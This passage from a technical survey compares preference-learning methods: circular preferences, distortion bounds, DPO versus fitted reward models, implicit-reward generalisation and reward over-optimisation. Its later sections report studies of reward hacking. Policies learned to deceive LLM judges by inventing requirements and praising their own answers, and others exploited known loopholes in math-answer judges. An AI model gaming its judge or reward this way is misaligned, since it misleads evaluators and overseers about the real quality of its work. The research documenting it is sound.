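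| Source of the margins | HPI faster | HPI slower | HPI-Clip faster | HPI-Clip slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | 8 of 13 | 1 | 9 of 13 | 1 |
| Learned from 100,000 comparisons | 10 of 13 | 1 | 9 of 13 | 1 |

Both methods were faster on the two tasks with circular preferences. But circular preferences don't explain most of the improvement, because eleven of the tasks had none and self-play can also handle them. Swamy's method averages the preference signal over a whole run, while HPI scores each moment separately. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the signal over longer and longer stretches, performance fell in most of the tasks. Yu likewise found that credit for each step mattered more than the choice between comparisons and returns.

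### How common circles are

Circles are a strong objection to fitted rewards only if they occur often, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Liu and colleagues simulated populations that hold the six possible rankings of three answers in random proportions, and about 6% of these populations had a circular majority. They also prove that with at least three judges, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But the proof assumes that people draw their rankings at random, with no answer having more than a limited advantage over the others. A single circle among thousands of answers is also enough to satisfy the theorem, and it might have little effect on a policy. They cite one study from 2001 for circles in real data.

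Other papers show that circles can occur but do not measure how often. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds them deliberately from a dataset that rates answers on several criteria, for example by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. The four resulting collections contain 216 to 363 examples each. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds circles in the choices of language models, which matters if a model judges the answers. It explains them as a mixture of several consistent orderings, like those of the three people in the table of motions.

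Ordinary preference data would often fail to reveal a circle, because finding one requires comparisons of all three pairs, with enough people judging each pair to establish which option the majority prefers.

A preference model can allow for circles and still use numerical scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates a score from each pair of lists. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score. The lists can work like positions on a clock face, where 12 o'clock beats 4, 4 beats 8, and 8 beats 12.

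### Strong and weak preferences count alike

Yu's gamble could also describe a population. An answer might be slightly better for 90% of users and very harmful to the other 10%. It would win 90% of the comparisons, and no circle would be involved. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much is lost by pooling people's comparisons in this way. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that each user chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

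$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k\,(u(A) - u(B))\big)$$

A larger *k* means more consistent choices. Suppose *k* is 5 and 20% of users value a specialised answer at 1 and an ordinary answer at 0. The other 80% value the specialised answer at 0 and the ordinary one at 0.1. The minority chooses the specialised answer 99% of the time, and the majority chooses the ordinary one 62% of the time. Each answer wins about half of the comparisons, but the average utility is 0.20 for the specialised answer and 0.08 for the ordinary one. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out.

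Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

The minimum distortion is about 2.5 when *k* is 5, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Nash learning achieves this minimum. Without a KL limit, the guarantee for a single fitted reward is the square of that minimum, or about 6.4. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with *k*. DPO has the same distortion as the fitted reward in this analysis. So a method that aims to win comparisons can give a better guarantee about average utility than one that maximises an average reward.

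The fitted reward does so badly because it cannot match all the pooled win rates at once and is less accurate on rarely compared pairs. If the KL limit then forces the policy to choose between two rarely compared answers, it may choose the wrong one. The examples of exponential distortion depend on people comparing a different mix of answers from the one the reference policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the distortion can be when the two match. The examples are also worst cases, so they do not show how much utility real users lose.

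The obvious remedy is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for this in the case of a single developer who must trade off better answers on some prompts against better answers on others. Two developers might agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about whether a medical question matters more than a stylistic one. Their comparisons would be identical although they want different models, so no algorithm that uses only the comparisons can satisfy both.

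Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. They then changed DPO to train the gap in implicit reward to equal the stated payment. With β fixed, an improvement worth $5 has a target log-ratio five times as large as one worth $1.

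In the clearest test, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run on the real judgements, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% with ordinary DPO. When larger payments counted for more, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%, as we would expect if training on payments gives more weight to more important differences.

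Because nobody paid, people may name amounts they would not spend. The amounts are also hard to compare between people, since a richer person may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This gives everyone's amounts the same spread, so someone who cares a great deal about most of the answers counts no more than someone who hardly cares.

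## Which route learns more from limited comparisons

Human judgements take time to collect, so it matters which route produces the better policy from the same number of them. In theory, the answer depends on whether the reward or the policy is easier to learn. In experiments, it also depends on whose behaviour people compared, because a fitted reward lets a program keep training on new behaviour after people stop judging.

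### Converting comparisons into ordinary rewards

If a true reward exists, learning from comparisons need not be much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this with a program that supplies rewards to an existing learning algorithm:

1. The program runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory as a yardstick.
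2. It keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far.
3. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the program checks how much these functions disagree about the gap between that trajectory and the yardstick.
4. If they nearly agree, it returns the gap without asking the judge.
5. Otherwise the judge compares the two trajectories many times. The program converts the share of wins into a gap, returns it, and drops the reward functions that no longer fit.

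The algorithm then needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards, provided it can tolerate small errors in them. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where *d* measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, *g* is the error the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible gaps. The number of training trajectories does not appear, so a long training run need not require more judgements than a short one. Large gaps are expensive, though. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so raising the largest possible gap from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by almost 900. The program must also know the link function. Wang and colleagues show that if there are even two candidates for it, the comparisons may not reveal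 which policy is best.

Ren and Xie found that comparisons of whole trajectories can be nearly as useful as one numerical score per trajectory, but both are less useful than a reward at every step. When trajectories become twice as long, their method needs 16 times as many to stay equally close to the best policy, while the best methods with a reward at every step need eight times as many. They prove that no method can avoid this extra data requirement with only one score per trajectory, even in an environment with two actions and no randomness.

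### When one of the models is too limited

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes end at the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards. In that case, both routes choose the parameters that make the recorded judgements most probable.

Fitting a separate reward model also can't add information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons contain, and the answers a policy generates during training contain no new human judgements. If a separate reward model helps, it must be by making the policy easier to find.

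*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* examines cases where one of the models cannot represent the right solution. It assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. It measures a policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Which route does better? |
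|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | Fitted reward, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Neither if both models have the same limits; otherwise either may |

The paper proves the second row with an example that has three answers. A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. All three are equally likely under the reference policy. The policy model represents each answer as a list of features, and C's features are the average of A's and B's. As a result, the policy can make A ten times as likely as C only by making B a tenth as likely as C.

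DPO has three kinds of comparison to fit:

- Between A and B, the judges split evenly, so the loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely.
- Between A and C, 73% prefer A, which pushes A's probability above C's.
- Between B and C, 73% prefer B, which pushes B's probability above C's and therefore A's below it.

The last two pressures cancel exactly, whatever the percentage. DPO therefore leaves all three answers equally likely, so the model gives the bad one a third of the time.

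A reward model without the same restriction finds the correct rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The second stage then finds the best policy that the features allow. When β is 0.1, this policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time, at the expense of B. It scores 0.89 after the KL penalty, compared with 0.67 for the uniform policy. DPO can't favour A over B in this way because it fits the policy to every comparison, and the judges like B as much as A.

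The same example favours DPO if the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three answers, so the second stage does not change the policy. DPO finds the best policy, which gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. *DDO-RM* (2026), which uses this theory to motivate its own method, warns that the results are stylised and do not show that fitting a reward first is always better. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise concludes that the choice depends on how much each model can represent and how much data there is.

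### A simple reward can have a complicated policy

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* argues that the policy is usually more limited than the reward model because it has more to represent. Even when both can represent the right solution, the policy may need more comparisons to find it.

The paper's example has a policy that writes two tokens. Only *k* of the *d* features of the first token affect its reward, so a program fitting a reward can look for a solution with few non-zero weights. The policy's probability for the first token must also reflect how good the second token is likely to be, which depends on the reference policy. Most of the *d* weights may then matter. With *n* comparisons, and ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the error bounds are

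$$\text{fitted reward: at most } \sqrt{\frac{k\ln d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 features and five of them matter. With 1,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.19 for the fitted reward and 1 for DPO. DPO's bound becomes the lower one at about 29,000 comparisons, and with 100,000 the bounds are 0.019 and 0.010. A much slower way of fitting the reward has a bound of (*k* ln *d*)/*n*, which is below DPO's for any number of comparisons. Both results assume that the weights for the second token are already known.

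In a test with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), researchers fitted a reward model and a DPO policy to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of answers. The separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This agrees with the theory, although a language model's reward may not be simple in the sense the proof requires.

Direct methods can have strong guarantees too. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) cites a guarantee that χPO, a relative of DPO, makes the best possible use of its data as long as the stored comparisons cover the behaviour of a single good policy.

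### Whether judging is easier than acting

Swamy and colleagues argue more broadly that judging behaviour can be easier than producing it. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. A language model's task is similar to walking the maze, because its probability for each token should reflect how well every possible continuation would turn out. If judging is easier, a reward model can learn to do it from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then train the agent to act without further human help.

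They tested this with models that summarise Reddit posts. Both versions used DPO as the optimiser, with the same comparisons, starting model and settings. The first version trained directly on the stored comparisons. For the second, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons and had the policy write 25 new summaries of each post. The reward model ranked the summaries, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The second version's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already trained on the same comparisons.

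More training data does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote new summaries, its win rate hardly changed. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

If judging has to be easier than writing for a fitted reward to help, its advantage should vanish on tasks where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tried two:

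- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. The fitted reward then added only about 1 point to the win rate.
- They scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A judge who knew that human summary could simply copy it. Here the fitted reward brought no improvement.

Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A post has few plausible two-word summaries, so the stored comparisons may have covered most of them. The ROUGE-L score depends on a human summary that was not in the reward model's input, so the fitted reward may have been inaccurate.

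The theory also implies that the advantage should disappear once there are enough comparisons for the policy to learn well from them directly. But the win-rate gap did not shrink as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues interpret this to mean that summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

A separate reward model also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, since the implicit reward is tied to a policy that has to learn the harder task. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

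One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be very hard. The experiment compared an implicit reward, supplied by a policy, with a separate reward model. Both were fitted to pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%, but the policy that supplied the implicit reward could not produce a single correct route.

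An implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose correct answers start with a probability of one in a billion. A reward gap of 5β between correct and incorrect answers requires at most a 148-fold increase in that probability, so the policy might still produce a correct answer only about once in 7 million attempts.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference in accuracy to how each type of reward handles wording. An implicit reward adds up the changes in each token's log-probability. If training makes "certainly" more likely at the start of an answer, it has to make other opening words less likely, including "absolutely", which means much the same. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

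In a simple test, a separate reward model and an implicit reward were trained on comparisons in which four phrases expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement. Both learned to rank these phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had taught the implicit reward to score the wrong paraphrases higher.

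The difference was smaller with ordinary data. These are the average shares of pairs that each reward ranked correctly, over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
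| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The separate reward model did better when the wording changed, but the implicit reward did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result. They also found that the separate reward model spread its scores more widely, even after they adjusted for overall scale. This wider spread should make later reinforcement learning faster.

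These figures measure how well each reward ranks answers, not how well a policy writes them. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing answers may still explain why DPO's policies are weaker, and suggest sensitivity to wording as another possible reason.

### Fresh answers or a separate reward

Most experiments that compare DPO with a fitted reward change several things at once. Swamy and colleagues cite studies from 2024 by the groups of Tajwar, Xu, Song and Tang, which all found that training on fresh answers beat training on stored comparisons alone. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Xu's group found that well-tuned PPO consistently beat DPO. But PPO differs from DPO in using a reward model, fresh answers and a different optimiser, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

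One of Swamy's experiments comes close to isolating the effect of the reward model. GPT-4o had compared stored summaries, all written by the starting model. The researchers fitted a reward model to these judgements and used it to rank other summaries by the starting model. Training on these rankings worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's original choices, so the reward model gave no clear benefit when all the summaries came from the starting model. It helped when the policy had already improved through DPO and then wrote new summaries for the reward model to rank.

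*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of training on newly written summaries. In both versions of its experiment, the same 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In one version, the policy wrote new summaries in every round, while in the other it trained for five passes on the first round's comparisons. Writing new summaries led to a significantly higher win rate and a higher reward.

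The training algorithm seems to matter less than whether the answers it trains on are fresh. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested DPO and GRPO on tasks with and without checkable answers. When trained on fresh answers, the two performed about equally well, and both did much better than DPO trained on stored comparisons. DPO also came close to the best results when a less frequently updated copy of the policy generated the answers, so they need not be completely fresh.

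For language models, the main practical benefit of a fitted reward therefore seems to be that it can score new answers without more human labelling. DPO can also learn from new answers without more labelling, but only if a reward model or some other judge compares them.

The algorithms may differ more when rewards are large. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compared DPO on fresh answers with a policy-gradient method that used the true reward, multiplied by 0.4, 1 or 4. The policy-gradient method's advantage grew with the multiplier. According to the paper, this is because DPO on fresh answers approximates the KL-penalised goal well only if the true reward gaps are not too large and the implicit reward already fits them closely.

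### Learning about behaviour before asking for comparisons

Yu's tests found that a fitted reward could match methods that used the same comparisons directly, but only on some tasks. On control tasks, unlabelled recordings can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train the program on such recordings before it sees any comparisons.

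The program first trains on recorded behaviour that has neither rewards nor judgements. It learns features of each state, how to predict which states will follow an action under many different policies, and a policy whose inputs include a list of a few hundred numbers that represents the task. Comparisons are then needed only to identify the right list. Finally, the program adjusts the list, features and policy together.

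Yang and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 comparisons each. The table shows each kind of agent's average score over four tasks. OPPO was the stronger of their two direct baselines, and OPRL had the best overall average of their three reward-fitting baselines.

| Agent | OPPO (direct) | OPRL (fitted reward) | New method, list only | New method, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 251 | 276 | 424 | 622 |
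| Walker | 247 | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 569 | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 24 | 337 | 69 | 571 |

OPRL beat OPPO on all four agents, though OPRL could also choose which trajectories to have compared. The new method still failed on one point-mass task, where the agent had to reach a corner that the recordings rarely covered. It scored 6, compared with 53 for OPRL.

Much of the improvement came from the preliminary learning. When the researchers kept that stage but then fitted a reward separately, the scores were 537 for Cheetah, 601 for Walker and 714 for Quadruped, still higher than OPRL's. The scores rose further when the researchers instead used the comparisons to adjust the features directly.

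The method is also closer to fitting a reward than its name suggests. Its derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under the method's other assumptions, the list of numbers is the set of weights. The method therefore resembles Sadigh's weighted features, except that the program learns the features from recordings instead of a designer choosing them.

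Reducing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score on the Quadruped tasks by only about 10%. A program supplied these judgements, but Yang and colleagues also used three datasets with human ones:

| Task | DPPO (direct) | LiRE (fitted reward) | New method, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a pen, human demonstrations | 76 | 5 | 70 |
| Moving a pen, mixed recordings | 75 | 14 | 89 |
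| Pressing a button | 50 | 70 | 71 |

The direct baseline easily beat the fitted reward on the pen tasks but lost by a wide margin on the button task. The researchers attribute LiRE's low pen scores to its need for the same stretches of behaviour to appear in several comparisons, so those scores are weak evidence about fitted rewards in general. The first pen dataset probably had too few recordings for the new method to learn from.

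### Computing costs and the choices developers make

Generating new answers during training reduces the number of human judgements needed but takes more computing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that generating answers takes about 60% of the computing in methods such as PPO and GRPO. DPO on stored comparisons skips this step during training, so it would need about 40% as much computing if everything else stayed the same.

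Swamy and colleagues observed in early 2025 that, despite the extra work, developers of the most capable language models almost always fitted a reward model and used it to judge fresh answers. They added that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from answers generated during training. Razin and colleagues list published systems that use reward models for other purposes, including filtering training data, choosing the best of several answers, and labelling comparisons for direct methods.

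Stored comparisons are more attractive when each trajectory takes a lot of resources to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to carry out long research tasks and uses DPO so that the agent doesn't have to run throughout training. An earlier version of the agent attempted each task several times, and the researchers scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best with each of the two worst and kept the pairs where the better attempt had a strictly higher score, which gave them about 21,000 comparisons. DPO then used only the order within each pair and discarded the size of the score difference.

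## Whether dropping the reward model stops errors from being exploited

Scoring new answers with a reward model lets a program learn more from each human comparison, but it also increases the risk of over-optimisation, because the policy has more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers have also measured over-optimisation in direct methods, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit.

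### How true quality peaks and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurements. Because human judgements would have cost too much, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and its scores counted as the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of the comparisons and optimised against those models with PPO or best-of-N sampling.

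The score on the fitted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

$$\text{best-of-N: } d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{PPO: } d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

Here α reflects how fast the true reward improves at first, and β reflects how quickly errors in the fitted reward reduce that improvement. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Under these formulas, the gain in true reward falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-N, or about seven times for PPO.

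Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors alone need not make the true reward fall. Suppose the fitted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers whose fitted reward is 2 points above the mean then have a true reward 1 point above the mean on average, and answers at 4 points have a true reward 2 points above. The true reward rises only half as much as the fitted reward, but it keeps rising. If the true reward does fall, the errors must follow some other pattern,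 such as being largest for the unusual answers that strong optimisation selects.

### Accurate about the comparisons, wrong about the behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found such a pattern in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, it brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The researchers generated good and bad trajectories by mixing random actions into a skilled policy, and the true reward decided every comparison. They used 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. These are the results with the largest set:

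| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the fitted reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning had successfully optimised the fitted reward, which in all three tasks scored the failing policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 by spinning the arm very fast, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

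In the Feeding task, almost every recorded trajectory approached the mouth from the front. In those trajectories, the spoon got closer to the mouth as it moved further back, and the fitted reward relied on the spoon's position instead of its distance from the mouth. The robot could then raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The held-out comparisons did not expose this error because they came from the same kind of trajectories. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward depends on something that accompanies good behaviour instead of on what makes the behaviour good.

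More comparisons do not necessarily help. The three dataset sizes match the number of possible pairs among 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, so the largest set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about eight times as many trajectories. New pairs of the same trajectories cannot show what happens behind the patient's head. In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. Success improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model an extra input recording whether the robot had scratched the right spot.

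Christiano's group dealt with unfamiliar behaviour by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The comparisons do not show whether size or colour matters. The method adds a short stated reason to each comparison and fits the reward so that features matching the reason account for the preference. When test conditions broke the link between size and colour, the reward's accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baseline methods.

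### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The DPO paper left open what over-optimisation would look like without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is similar to the other two, but stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches a fixed margin. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

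With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The runs with the loosest constraints peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The PPO formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. This supports the case for IPO, which until then rested on theory and an experiment with three possible answers.

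Direct methods over-optimise for a different reason. A policy trained on a fitted reward can exploit an error only after producing an answer that the reward model overrates. DPO can go wrong without generating new answers, because its loss controls only the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities, so both can fall. In a small test with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods they tested moved much of the probability to trajectories outside that comparison.

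Training on fresh answers reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang's group in which both kinds of training over-optimised, though training on stored answers did more damage. The paper suggests that the cause may be regularisation based only on stored answers, and it reweights those answers to compensate.

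Fresh answers also need a judge, whose errors can affect the policy. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) considers continuous scoring during training more vulnerable to exploitation than a few rounds of offline training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no sign of exploitation after two such rounds, in which a reward model picked the best new answers for DPO. But the second round's policy beat the first's only 52.1% of the time, so the test did not optimise the policy very strongly.

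### A limit that applies to both routes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward from *M* comparisons when the KL divergence may not exceed *K*:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this formula σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof allows the policy to use the comparisons in any way, so the limit also applies to direct methods. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference does not raise the limit, but it may expose the policy to more errors. The logarithm also grows slowly. If *p* is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit it sets by only 37%.

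The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models do generalise, but in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the highest true reward still grew roughly as the square root of ln *M*, as predicted, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest fitted model, ln *M* without the square root described the data about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train policies, so they have not tested the formula on DPO.

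### When the judge becomes the target

Ranks and win rates discard the sizes of rewards but still depend on a judge, and a policy can learn to win comparisons by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by treating the verdicts of the large language model gpt-oss-120b as the truth and training smaller judges to reproduce them. In one test, a policy was trained with GRPO on win rates from an 8-billion-parameter judge, much as in Pref-GRPO.

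A judge that gave its verdict immediately agreed with the large model on 90.0% of pairs, but the policy trained with it still learned to win by its verdicts while doing badly by the large model's. A judge that reasoned first agreed on 94.8%, and its policy did well by both. But that policy had learned to deceive both the judge and the large model by making up requirements that its own answer met and repeatedly praising the answer.

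The policy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. A second judge is therefore not a reliable check on the first. In Liu and colleagues' related tests with judges that gave numerical scores without reasoning, larger judges only delayed the exploitation, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

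Developers may be able to predict which flaw a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 known types of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept when marking mathematics answers right or wrong. They multiplied how often the starting policy produces each type by how often the judge accepts it. If a policy writes 256 answers per update, a type that makes up 4% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards. A type that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one, so it should spread later, if at all.

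Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the type with the highest product spread first. The type the judge accepted most readily spread first in only six. The judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while a related one with 93.3% was exploited in one of three. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where few answers earn a reward and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes each reward count for about 2.6 times as much. When the researchers blocked the type that had spread first, another spread instead, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

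The runs were artificial in that Lyu and colleagues first trained the policy on some examples of these answers, which a policy with 1.5 billion parameters almost never produces unprompted. Without this step, no exploitation appeared within 300 updates.

### Testing a reward before training on it

Because a reward model is separate from the policy, developers can test and correct it before any policy trains on it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how much this helps by comparing training with and without a reward model on the same flawed comparisons.

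The experiment began with a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But a comparison does not record why an answer won, so both routes reinforced the word. The share of answers containing it rose from 19% to nearly 100% under both PPO and DPO.

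The researchers then scored pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the word. The reward model gave the higher score to the answer with the word in 76.9% of pairs, and the implicit reward of the final DPO policy was higher for that answer in 74.4%. Developers could have run this test on the reward model before training a policy. The implicit reward did not exist until DPO had changed the policy, and by then developers could have counted the word in the policy's answers instead. A developer who plans to use DPO could still fit a reward model to the comparisons just to look for such biases, though the two kinds of reward may generalise differently.

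A bias can grow even when the reward model passes the test. Hahm and colleagues also selected answers with outside reward models that did not favour the word, and it still became more common because the answers containing it were better. The bias stopped growing only when they removed the link between the word and quality.

Audits of widely used reward models have found many biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five strong reward models and still found the familiar biases related to length, flattery of the user and overconfidence, along with biases towards the style of particular language models and the order of answers. Adjusting the reward model's internal representations reduced some of these biases but had little effect on others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures where reward models depart from human judgement, using pairs of answers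 that differ in a single feature. It traces such biases to the training comparisons and reduces them by retraining on pairs that penalise the feature. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds value biases that arise earlier, in the language model on which developers build the reward model.

Part of this work can be automated. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, and these pointed to six possible biases. Retraining three reward models on data designed to counter these biases improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

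### What test scores reveal about the trained policy

Improving a reward model's test score is useful only if the policy improves too. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly on picking the one correct answer out of four. The best model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. The scores predicted results well for best-of-N sampling but less well for PPO. Results could be much worse when the reward model was built from a different language model family from the policy, so the top-scoring reward model may not produce the best policy.

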